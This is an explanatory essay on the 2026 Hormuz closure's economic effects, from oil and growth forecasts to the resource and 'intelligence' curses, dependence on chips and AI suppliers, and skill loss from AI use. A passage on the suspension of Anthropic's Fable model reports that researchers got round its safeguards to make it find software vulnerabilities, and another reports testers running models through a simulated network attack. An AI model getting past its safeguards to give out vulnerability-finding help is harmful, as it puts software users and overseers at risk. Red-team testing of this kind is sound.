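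On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel between the Persian Gulf and the open sea, and hit refineries and other energy sites in the region, according to PBS's *IMF cuts the outlook for global growth* (2026). About 20 million barrels of oil had passed through the strait each day, nearly a fifth of the oil the world uses. Prokerala's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026), quoting the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts this flow at roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. Tankers also carried about a fifth of the world's traded liquefied natural gas through the strait, most of it from Qatar, according to the EIA.

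The price of oil almost doubled in the first months and peaked in April. Ceasefires and a memorandum between Iran and the United States then persuaded traders that the shortage would be brief, so they ran down their stocks instead of hoarding. According to the IMF's July *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), energy cost about 25 per cent more than before the war. But the fighting resumed, and the United States reimposed its naval blockade of Iran. In mid-October, Lawder (2026) reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that oil was above $100 a barrel.

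Some oil had bypassed the strait from the start, because Saudi Arabia can pump crude across the country to Yanbu on the Red Sea and the United Arab Emirates can pump it to Fujairah, just outside the strait. Then the Houthis, a Yemeni movement allied with Iran, began attacking Saudi-linked ships in the Red Sea. In late September, Gnana (2026) reported in *Oil flows through Strait of Hormuz rise on Saudi pivot* that Saudi Arabia was sending more oil back through Hormuz, and that combined traffic through the region's three main oil chokepoints was 61 per cent below its prewar level.

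By early December most of the crude was moving again, at great expense. Naharnet's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026) cites the consultancy Rystad Energy's estimate that Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of crude a day in November, against 15 to 16 million before the war. (The 20 million figure also includes refined products such as diesel.) About a third went by pipeline. The rest passed through the strait at night, in tankers that switched off their location signals, kept to a lane that American forces protect, and transferred their cargo to other ships in the Gulf of Oman. Iran hit at least 33 vessels in November, and 26 seafarers have died since the war began.

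Crude cost roughly 30 per cent more than before the war, and some buyers also paid much more for transport. Freight to Asia reached as much as $37 a barrel, more than five times the old rate. At that peak, an Asian refinery paid about $30 a barrel extra to ship oil that had cost around $70 before the war. Other cargo had recovered much less than oil. Schuler (2026), in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, put vessel traffic through the strait in mid-November at about 65 per cent below normal, though the count probably misses some ships that sail with their signals off.

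### The forecasts for world growth

In January the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3 per cent in 2026. In April the IMF (2026) cut the forecast to 3.1 per cent, although it said that later data would have raised it to 3.4 per cent without the war. The April forecast assumed that the fighting would last only a few more weeks and that the region's exports would return to normal by the middle of the year. The July *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) lowered the forecast to 3.0 per cent. The October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) raised it to 3.1 per cent, as Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports, although the IMF now expected the strait to stay shut until March 2027.

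All four numbers are forecasts. Nobody will know how much the world economy grew in 2026 until next year, and statisticians will keep revising the figure after that.

The expected length of the closure grew by many months, but the growth forecast hardly changed. In April the IMF described an "adverse" scenario in which oil averaged about $100 a barrel in 2026. In October it assumed a price close to that, $95.74, yet Lawder notes that its October growth forecast was about the same as in April's most optimistic scenario.

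The IMF estimates that closing the strait would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points this year if nobody had found other supplies. Rerouted Gulf oil, higher production elsewhere, sales from storage and the world's lower use of oil per dollar of output reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. These model estimates depend on a guess about what would have happened if suppliers had not responded.

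In 2025 the world used about 103 million barrels of oil a day at an average price of about $68, which came to about 2.2 per cent of world output. The IEA expects oil use to be about 2.5 per cent lower in 2026, and the IMF expects the average price to be 41 per cent higher, so spending on oil would rise to about 3 per cent of output. By a rough calculation, this implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.07, compared with 0.08 from the figures for the 1970s. Oil seems as hard to replace at short notice as it was fifty years ago, though subsidies that hid the price from some users may have made it look harder to replace than it is.

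The world had to give up much less oil this time, 2.5 per cent compared with the 13 per cent that Baqaee and Farhi estimate for the 1970s. Multiplying the 2.5 per cent cut by the average of the old and new cost shares gives a loss of only about 0.07 per cent of output, less than a quarter of the IMF's 0.3 points. Likely causes of the gap include more expensive gas and the other spending that households give up to pay for fuel. One of the largest is the output that the Gulf itself lost.

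The IMF's October forecast has its Middle East and Central Asia region shrinking by 0.3 per cent in 2026, after growing by 3.7 per cent in 2025. The region produces roughly 7 to 8 per cent of world output on the IMF's weights, so this four-point drop takes about 0.3 points off world growth. The IMF expects world growth to slow by 0.4 points, from 3.5 to 3.1 per cent, so the region that sells the oil accounts for about three-quarters of the forecast slowdown. Hou (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the IMF expects the advanced economies to grow by 2.1 per cent, slightly faster than the 2.0 per cent in 2025.

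### Which buyers lost most

GDP understates what buyers lost, as it did with German gas. If a country imports oil worth 3 per cent of its GDP and the price rises by 41 per cent, it pays about 1.2 per cent of GDP more for the same oil, even if every factory keeps running. The extra money goes to producers who can still sell oil, in places such as Norway and Texas, and to tanker owners.

Poorer importers lose more than richer ones. In April the IMF cut its combined growth forecast for 2026 and 2027 by 0.5 percentage points for low-income energy importers and by 0.2 points for advanced economies that import energy. Exchange rates are part of the reason, because oil is sold in dollars and investors tend to move money out of poor countries in a crisis, which weakens their currencies. If oil rises by 30 per cent in dollars while a currency loses 10 per cent of its value against the dollar, the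 local price of oil rises by about 44 per cent before any change in tax.

The closure also made food more expensive. Manufacturers make nitrogen fertiliser mostly from natural gas, and the Gulf exports a great deal of this fertiliser, so the closure both raised the price of gas and held up fertiliser shipments. Farmers who buy less fertiliser get smaller harvests, and the shortage takes months to reach the shops. The IMF's worst April scenario was not a forecast but assumed a more severe war, with food commodities costing 5 per cent more than otherwise in 2026 and 10 per cent more in 2027. In October the IMF forecast that world inflation would rise from 4.1 to 4.7 per cent in 2026, mainly because of energy and food. That total does not separate the two, so the part that came through fertiliser is unclear, but it weighs most on families who spend a large part of their income on food.

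By October the IMF had lowered its growth forecasts for about 47 per cent of the world's economies. It found that 32 economies accounted for 95 per cent of world growth, down from 54 in April. India was an exception among the poorer oil importers, with expected growth of 7 per cent.

### Cushions that run out and a boom that hides the loss

Some of the four cushions in the IMF's estimate will last longer than others. The world's lower oil use per dollar of output will continue next year, as will most of the roughly 2 million barrels a day of extra production outside the Gulf. That increase is nearly as large as the 2 to 3 million barrels a day of Gulf crude still missing in November, which helps explain why the IEA expected a surplus in the last quarter.

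Stocks are different because each barrel can be used only once. Members of the IEA must hold enough oil to cover 90 days of net imports. That is ample for a closure of a few weeks, but a closure of more than a year can exhaust it. Selling 3 million barrels a day from storage uses up about 1.1 billion barrels in a year. The IMF warned in October that inventories were falling towards levels at which prices could jump sharply. Governments and traders will eventually have to refill their tanks, so part of the cost of the 2026 closure will come in later years, through extra demand for oil.

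Rerouting depends on the war, since the night shuttles need American warships and crews willing to take the risk. Rystad expects Gulf countries to spend $20 billion to $30 billion over the next four or five years on new pipelines, which would make the bypass permanent.

Investment in AI makes the cost of the oil shortage harder to see in overall growth forecasts. Companies have been spending heavily on data centres and chips, and Lawder reports that the IMF attributed the slight improvement in its October forecast largely to this spending. It raised its forecasts most for countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. The drop from January's forecast of 3.3 per cent to October's 3.1 per cent therefore understates the cost of the war, because it is partly offset by a boom that would probably have happened anyway. The boom's gains also don't reach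 every country hurt by the shortage. South Korea imports nearly all its oil, but it sells memory chips, and the IMF expects it to grow by 3.3 per cent. Low-income importers that sell no chips face higher fuel bills without that income.

The two forces could also start pushing in the same direction. According to Hou, the IMF sees a risk that energy limits will weaken the AI boom, and another that investors will reconsider its profits. The Gulf also supplies chipmaking materials, such as Qatari helium.

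### What the sellers lost

The October forecasts for the Gulf's exporters are far worse than anything the IMF expects for buyers.

| Country | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2027 | Implied output in 2027 (2025 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuwait | −16.7 per cent | +17.1 per cent | 97.5 |
| Iraq | −16.0 per cent | +19.0 per cent | 100.0 |
| Qatar | −15.6 per cent | +18.8 per cent | 100.3 |
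| Bahrain | −11.3 per cent | +13.9 per cent | 101.0 |
| United Arab Emirates | −3.9 per cent | +7.7 per cent | 103.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | −3.3 per cent | +7.9 per cent | 104.3 |

The growth figures are the IMF's, as Prokerala reports them, and the last column compounds them. The 2027 rebound depends on the strait reopening in March. The IMF's regional director, Jihad Azour, has warned that the Gulf will not soon return to its prewar growth path, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IMF warns Gulf economies will not return to pre-war growth soon*.

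Geography explains most of the ranking. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have no coast outside the Gulf. Iraq has a pipeline to Turkey, but most of its oil comes from the south and leaves by sea. Saudi Arabia has a pipeline to its Red Sea coast. Oman's main coast lies beyond the strait, and its economy should grow by 4.1 per cent, though Sergie (2026), in *Gulf faces economic contraction nearly as acute as COVID shock*, also credits the government's pre-war reforms.

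Saudi Arabia's second route protected it only until the war reached that route too. In April the IMF still expected the Saudi economy to grow, but between July and October it cut its 2026 growth forecast by five percentage points, as the Houthis attacked Saudi shipping and fired missiles at the country. A second route protects a country much less if the same enemy can threaten both.

Real GDP in some ways overstates the sellers' losses, because it counts barrels at constant prices and so leaves out the gain from selling each one for more. When the price is 41 per cent higher, an exporter needs only 71 per cent of its old volume to earn the same revenue, before the extra cost of freight and insurance. Saudi Arabia may therefore have earned nearly as much from oil as before, while Kuwait can have sold very little early in the closure. Kuwait can pump its unsold oil later, so it permanently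 loses only the interest on the delayed revenue and whatever the price falls by in the meantime. A hotel worker in Doha, by contrast, cannot later recover the wages lost in a year without tourists.

The harm from a fall in GDP also depends on a country's savings. Kuwait and Qatar own investment funds worth several times their annual output and can keep paying salaries for years. Iraq has no such fund and gets around nine-tenths of its government revenue from oil, so a similar fall is likely to do far more harm there.

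### The resource curse

A loss of this size raises the question of why countries let themselves depend so heavily on one export. The economic geographer Richard Auty popularized the phrase "resource curse" in 1993, and writers have since used it for several mechanisms.

An oil boom can hurt a country's other exporters through the exchange rate. Suppose a furniture maker exports chairs at $100 each, and a chair costs 350 units of local money to make. At 4 units to the dollar, the maker earns 400 and keeps 50. An oil boom brings in dollars and pushes the rate to 3. The same chair now earns 300, so the maker loses 50 on each one and closes. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the trouble Dutch factories had when the Netherlands began exporting gas. When the oil income falls, the country no longer has the factories to replace it.

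Relying on oil can also affect a country's politics. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to educate its people so they can earn money, and they have a reason to ask how it spends the revenue. Oil revenue can weaken both incentives, because the government can pay for its army and buy support without taxing its citizens. Political scientists call a state funded this way a rentier state. Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic.

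The best-known evidence on growth comes from Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, who reported in 1995 that countries with high resource exports relative to GDP in 1971 grew more slowly over the next two decades. Critics objected that this ratio can be high mainly because the rest of the economy is small, which may have other causes. A country that exports $10 billion of oil looks ten times as dependent if its GDP is $50 billion as it would if its GDP were $500 billion. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte (2008) instead measured the value of resources in the ground and found that richer deposits went with faster growth. Frederick van der Ploeg and Steven Poelhekke replied that this measure is also biased, because statisticians calculate it from current extraction, and well-run countries extract more. They think the harm comes from volatile prices rather than the resources themselves.

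The political evidence is also in dispute. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for governments to become more authoritarian as oil income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that foreign companies took most of the profit before the 1970s, so an effect should appear only after governments nationalised their oil. They did find one in the later decades.

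Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik (2006) offer the most useful way to reconcile the evidence. In their data, natural resources go with slow growth where institutions are weak but do little harm where institutions are strong. Norway was already a democracy with high taxes and honest courts when it found oil in 1969, and it still taxes its citizens heavily and saves most of the oil money. The resource curse is therefore a tendency that depends on institutions, and its strength is quite uncertain.

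The 2026 shock supports the narrow claim that volatility is a large part of the harm of depending on one export. It adds little else to this debate. Kuwait's output fell because ships could not leave, which would have happened under any government.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended the political part of the argument to AI in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states build schools and roads partly because educated, healthy workers produce more and pay more tax, and that companies train staff because they need them. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, states and companies would earn their income from AI and have much less reason to invest in people. People would also lose their leverage, since a strike does little to an employer who doesn't need the strikers. The workers who pulled the plugs from steam engines in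 1842 had leverage because the mills still needed them.

Drago and Laine do not think this is inevitable. They propose making AI safe enough that governments have no excuse to centralise control of it, spreading AI tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and strengthening democratic institutions before people's bargaining power declines.

The argument fits Restrepo's model, in which nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, so governments have to collect their revenue from them. That would be a very large change for the rich countries of the OECD, which now get about half of their tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions.

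But this depends on AI doing nearly all essential work, and Jones and Tonetti leave open whether it ever will. If AI still can't do some of that work, a government short of electricians and nurses would have more reason to train people than it has today.

Even if AI could do everything, oil states would be an imperfect guide to the economy that followed. Oil under the ground usually belongs to the state, while private companies own most of the chips and models and could move some of them abroad. A government would have to tax or seize the income from them, and the companies would bargain. That might protect citizens from an all-powerful state, but it could also leave both the state and its citizens dependent on a few firms, which would be no better for the citizens. Drago and Laine's argument covers companies as well as governments, so the problem would largely remain, though companies would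 hold more of the power.

The Gulf monarchies count partly against the theory. Kuwait and Qatar collect almost no tax from their citizens, yet give them free schooling, health care and secure government jobs. Rulers may do this from a sense of duty or because they fear unrest, so either way tax revenue is not their only reason to look after people. But citizens have little say in government, and the foreign workers who make up most of the population get far fewer benefits. A comfortable life that depends on the ruler's goodwill is quite close to what Drago and Laine fear.

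Voting is the strongest reply to Drago and Laine. Norwegians kept their influence after oil because they could vote out their government, and people who no longer worked could still vote. Drago and Laine would answer that elections survive partly because governments need the cooperation of voters. Norway's experience cannot settle this, because its government never stopped needing workers. Most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay tax on what they earn.

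A "compute curse" would be a narrower version, in which a country depends on hosting data centres for foreign customers. Data centres employ few people once they are built, and their exports could push up the exchange rate just as oil does. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are both investing in data centres to reduce their dependence on oil. In October the IMF noted that the Gulf exporters' share in the technology boom would depend critically on normal maritime trade, so closing the strait can hold up data centres as well as oil exports. Kuwait can wait until next year to sell the oil it could not ship in 2026, but a data centre that stands idle for a year loses that year's output for good, and its chips are a year closer to being obsolete.

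## How easily computing power could be replaced or rerouted

Unused computing time can't be stored as oil can, but chips last for years. A country that loses its chip supplier can therefore keep using the chips it already has, while a country that loses its oil supplier runs short within weeks or months.

| | Oil | Computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage | Tanks hold months of imports | None, but chips last about five or six years |
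| Producers | Dozens of countries | One firm makes most leading-edge chips |
| Time to add supply | Months for shale wells, up to a decade for a large offshore field | Two to five years for a chip factory, one to three for a data centre |
| Delivery to a distant user | Weeks by tanker | Under a second by cable |
| What it needs | Wells, pipelines, refineries | Lithography machines, memory, pure gases, electricity |
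| What can stand in for it | Other fuels, slowly | Better software, smaller models, people |

Computing power, like electricity, has to be used as it is produced. But it can be supplied over much longer distances, so a customer in Japan can use a data centre in Texas.

### From lithography machines to data centres

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon with light. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips to other firms' designs, took about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and makes most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply practically all of this memory, and SK Hynix sold more than half of it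 in 2025.

Data centres are also concentrated. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI systems. Electricity is the least concentrated part of the chain. The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. However, the United States accounted for about 45 per cent of that use, and many of its local grids are short of capacity.

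Computing power depends on all of these stages, whereas an oil importer that loses one of ten suppliers can still buy from the other nine. If each of four stages had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious stoppage in any year, the chance of at least one stoppage that year would be nearly 8 per cent.

New factories take too long to help in a crisis. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024.

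The further up the supply chain a stoppage occurs, the longer it takes to harm users. If ASML stopped shipping machines, chip factories could keep working with their existing ones. If TSMC stopped making chips, data centres could keep running on those already installed. If grid power failed, data centres would rely on their diesel generators, which typically have enough fuel for a day or two.

### A test with helium

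The Gulf war disrupted one small part of this chain, the supply of helium, which chipmakers use to draw heat away from the silicon. Qatar, which produced around 30 per cent of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas, stopped production after Iranian attacks on its gas plants. A physicist told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon could do the same job but might cost 10,000 times as much. Like the coal in Allen's weaving mill, helium is a small part of the cost but hard to do without. It accounts for only about 0.5 to 1 per cent of the cost of making chips, according to the credit-rating agency Fitch in IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*.

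Early forecasts were alarming. In Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*, a helium consultant compared the coming shortage to a tsunami still a thousand miles offshore. Taiwan looked the most exposed. In *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, Hsiao (2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier.

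After ten weeks of war, Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, found that the helium shortage had no measurable effect on chip sales or production. In November, with about 30 per cent of the world's supply still missing, a chemist interviewed by Marketplace had not heard of any chip plant closing. The shortage did affect some chipmakers' suppliers. For example, one of the three companies that sell helium to Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, has restricted deliveries.

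Chipmakers escaped the helium shortage mainly because they could outbid other users. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, report that spot prices more than doubled early in the war and that chip companies buy about a quarter of all helium. With 30 per cent of supply gone, they needed little more than a third of what was left. Doubling the price would add at most about 1 per cent to their costs. Consistent with this, Hutcheson reports that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the shortage to cut its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each quarter of 2026. Users with less money, such as research laboratories, presumably went without.

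Suppliers also found other routes, and by July the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). TSMC recycles 80 to 90 per cent of the helium it uses. Underground caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year, but a year's worth of chipmakers' use would have replaced all the missing Qatari helium for only about ten months.

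Governments have begun to protect their helium supplies. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, 2026) and was already planning a reserve (DIGITIMES, *China moves to build helium reserve*, 2026). The United States sold its federal reserve in 2024 but added helium to its list of critical materials in October 2026.

The war also disrupted supplies of other chipmaking chemicals. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix suppliers seek war-cost payback after US-Iran shock* that materials suppliers had run down their stocks by June and wanted customers to pay the higher costs.

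This is good evidence that chipmakers can survive the loss of an input that many other industries also use, because they can afford to outbid those industries for the remaining supply. It is weak evidence that they could survive a stoppage at ASML, because only chipmakers buy its machines and they would have no other industry to outbid.

### If Taiwan's factories stopped

Estimates of the cost of losing Taiwan's chips vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a year without Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost makers of electronic devices about $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing the factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. In 2022 the research firm Rhodium Group put the revenue at risk for companies that use Taiwanese chips at up to $1.6 trillion a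 year. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output, and a blockade about half as much. Besides the loss of chips, Bloomberg's figures include lost trade with China and turmoil in financial markets.

TSMC's sales in 2025 were about $120 billion, or 0.1 per cent of world output, so under Hulten's theorem losing all of its production would cut world output by about the same share. Rhodium's estimate of $1.6 trillion in lost revenue was roughly 1.6 per cent of world output in 2022. Lost revenue overstates lost output, because a carmaker that builds fewer cars also buys less steel, but the true loss would still probably be several times larger than the theorem implies, because a missing chip can stop the production of something worth far more. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers lost production of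 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in sales in the chip shortage of 2021, often for lack of chips worth a few dollars each.

Losing the supply of new chips might affect users of AI later than carmakers. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and each chip lasts six years, most of the stock is recent. It would shrink by less than 2 per cent after one year without new chips and by 11 per cent after three. But after the first year, companies would have only about half the computing power they had planned on. Spending on new data centres, which has supported economic growth in 2026, would also collapse.

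Better software would let the remaining chips do more. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. By contrast, the energy the world uses per dollar of output has recently fallen by 1.5 per cent a year, and at that pace would take about 46 years to halve. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites another Epoch finding, that the price of a given level of AI performance can fall by a factor of between nine and several hundred in a year, depending on the task.

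These gains might slow in a chip shortage. Part of the fall in price comes from better hardware and competition between suppliers, and researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Users might also spend the savings on harder tasks, as Jevons would have expected, and still feel short of chips. Even so, there seems to be much more room to economize on computing power in AI than there has been to economize on oil.

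### If running chips stopped

A power cut, a cyberattack or a software fault can put working chips out of use within seconds. In October 2025, a fault in the system that Amazon's cloud business uses to look up its own network addresses disrupted services for most of a day. Banking, games and messaging apps around the world stopped working, although the chips were undamaged.

Customers can protect themselves by keeping copies of their software and data at a second site, but only if that site has spare computing capacity. If a company has three equal data centres, each 60 per cent busy, and one fails, the other two can take over all the work by running at 90 per cent. If each was 90 per cent busy, about a quarter of the work has to stop. Owners of AI chips have a strong reason to keep them busy, because the chips are expensive and soon go out of date.

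AI companies have one reserve that an oil importer lacks. They use much of their computing power to train new models and run experiments, and they could pause that work to keep existing services running. The pause would delay future models but wouldn't immediately interrupt the work of people who use those services. A company that only rents computing power to run its own software would have less work it could pause.

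### If a supplier withdrew a model

Users can also lose access to an AI model while all the chips keep running. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the AI company on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it cut off everyone.

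In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of the dispute, Anthropic reports that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same ones. After Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

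Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University asked in The National (2026) why any company would rely on American models for important work if the government could have them withdrawn at any moment. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners.

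The suspension of Fable did little measurable harm to programmers. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable during its first three days and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared software project. During the suspension, the share of pull requests that named Fable fell from 82 per cent to under 1 per cent, and about three-quarters named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Daily pull requests per developer were 4.8 before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

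Hua also compared the share of changes that the projects accepted within a week for Fable's users and a control group of 8,908 developers who had never used it. Access to Fable raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 1.4-point fall to a 4.3-point rise. When access returned, only 27 per cent of the original users' pull requests mentioned Fable.

This is good evidence that losing the best model for a few weeks need not slow programmers down, but it is a mild test of dependence, because the developers had had only three days to get used to Fable and could switch to another model from the same company without changing their tools. Acceptance is also a weak measure of useful work, since developers merged 95 per cent of a sample of these changes themselves, and nearly all changes were accepted even before Fable. A hospital or bank that had spent two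 years building its procedures around one supplier's models might fare much worse if it lost them all.

An open-weight model offers some protection, because anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, and no government can easily recall the copies. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The gap can be wider for particular tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried the open-weight Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

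*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski think that few countries could train such models, but that many could run models on their own soil. They therefore recommend a mix of guaranteed access to foreign models, open-weight models, shared regional computing and ordinary cybersecurity. That would protect a country against the withdrawal of a model, but the country would still need imported chips.

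The June order may speed up the search for alternatives. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the order undermines the administration's own plan to export American AI, because other countries already want to rely less on American technology. Inventors reacted similarly when they adapted British machines to Indian cotton, except that the threat here is political and the price of American models has not risen.

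### Tied to one supplier

Switching gets harder as a company builds more of its work around one model. Schieferdecker calls this "software production lock-in". A software company may write its instructions, tests and internal documents to suit one AI system, connect its tools through the supplier's own interface and train its staff to work with that system. The company can then own all its finished software and still depend on the AI supplier to change it. Schieferdecker draws on Arthur and on cloud computing research that attributes much of the difficulty of changing supplier to incompatible interfaces.

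The argument is plausible, but Schieferdecker does not measure how hard it would be to switch. The market is concentrated. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributes half of the AI-assisted changes it identified in public software projects to one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. But developers may use it because they prefer it, not because switching is difficult.

This lock-in is easier to escape than dependence on oil, partly because a company selling a rival AI system can offer discounts to win customers over, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, while nobody owns the whole alternative to oil. AI may also reduce the cost of leaving, since a model that can write software can help rewrite a company's connections for a new supplier. It would help much less with staff habits or records that the old supplier holds.

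### How much work depends on AI today

The economy already depends heavily on computers, because payments, deliveries and hospital records all run on them, but it depends much less on AI. In the summer of 2025, only about one in ten American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, though the share has very likely grown since.

Software is further along in adopting AI than most industries. Daniotti and colleagues, cited in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), estimated that AI wrote 29 to 30 per cent of American contributors' functions in the programming language Python by the end of 2024. In the projects covered by *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, changes visibly made with help from AI tools rose from 1.6 per cent of human activity in December 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026. The second measure is lower partly because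 many programmers use AI without leaving a trace.

But the work AI does would not necessarily stop without it. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work, and some improvement among the less experienced. ChatGPT was only a few months old and far less capable than current systems, so the result may no longer hold.

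For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), researchers asked knowledge workers to go without language models for four days and keep diaries, which revealed gaps in how they worked without the tools. But the participants had volunteered, knew when their tools would come back, and could postpone difficult tasks for that long. Such a short absence also can't show what would happen to a firm that had already let go the people who used to do the work.

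## Whether an automated economy could still change course

Firms can usually buy computers faster than they can rebuild skills that their staff have lost. If an automated economy lost its machines or electricity, or if people came to want a different economy, much would depend on what people could still do for themselves and on whether anyone was both able and willing to change things.

### A model of skills that do not come back

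AI that supplies finished answers spares people the work of diagnosing faults, trying alternatives and correcting mistakes. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, calls this work exploration and argues that it also maintains people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In the model, every quantity runs from 0 to 1, and using AI reduces exploration:

exploration = usual exploration − α × AI use

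Here α is the amount of exploration that AI replaces. Skill then rises or falls with the balance between practice and disuse:

change in skill = η × exploration × skillᵞ × (1 − skill) − ρ × (1 − exploration) × skill

The first part is the skill people gain by practising, at a speed set by η, and the second is the skill they lose through disuse, at a speed set by ρ. The crucial assumption is that γ is greater than 1, so people learn more from practice when they have more skill left to build on. If γ is 2, a team that has lost half its skill gains roughly a quarter as much from an hour's practice, because it has fewer mentors and working routines, while its losses from disuse only halve. Below some level of skill, practice therefore cannot keep up with disuse.

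The values Battu uses for illustration (η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, α = 0.6) give these results:

| AI use | Exploration | Level at which skill settles | Level below which skill drains away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | none is high enough |

People lose some skill but keep most of it when AI use is at or below 0.58. Above that level, skill falls towards zero whatever its starting point. It recovers if people give up AI before it drops below 0.05. After that, it keeps falling even without AI, and only deliberate teaching, such as apprenticeships, can raise it back above 0.05.

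With these numbers, if skill halved every two years without practice, people would have to use AI to the full for about fifteen years to pass the point of no return. But Battu chose the numbers to show the mechanism, not to match any real workforce. The tipping point also depends on γ. If γ is below 1, practice helps most when skill is low, and people recover smoothly once they stop using AI.

Losing skill may do little harm until conditions change. In the model, the chance of moving from a familiar routine to a better one depends on skill and on how hard the move is. Cutting skill from 0.8 to 0.4 might make an easy move 3.5 times rarer, and a move three times as hard about 43 times rarer. Output could therefore stay high while people were losing the ability to do anything else.

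Firms have too little reason to prevent this, because others get some of the benefit of a skilled workforce, as they do with the parts maker's second source of power. Battu does not conclude that people should avoid AI, because a system that asks users for their own diagnosis first, or gives them competing explanations to test, could increase exploration. That would make α negative and raise skill.

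### What tests of skill loss have found

Battu's model is theoretical. To test it, Battu proposes bringing groups to the same level of AI use in different ways and then giving them unfamiliar problems. If only current AI use matters, the groups should do equally well. Published experiments are mostly simpler and measure how well people work without AI soon after using it.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students, described in Tsipursky's *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (2026). Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without AI. A chatbot designed to guide students without giving away answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not lower their exam scores.

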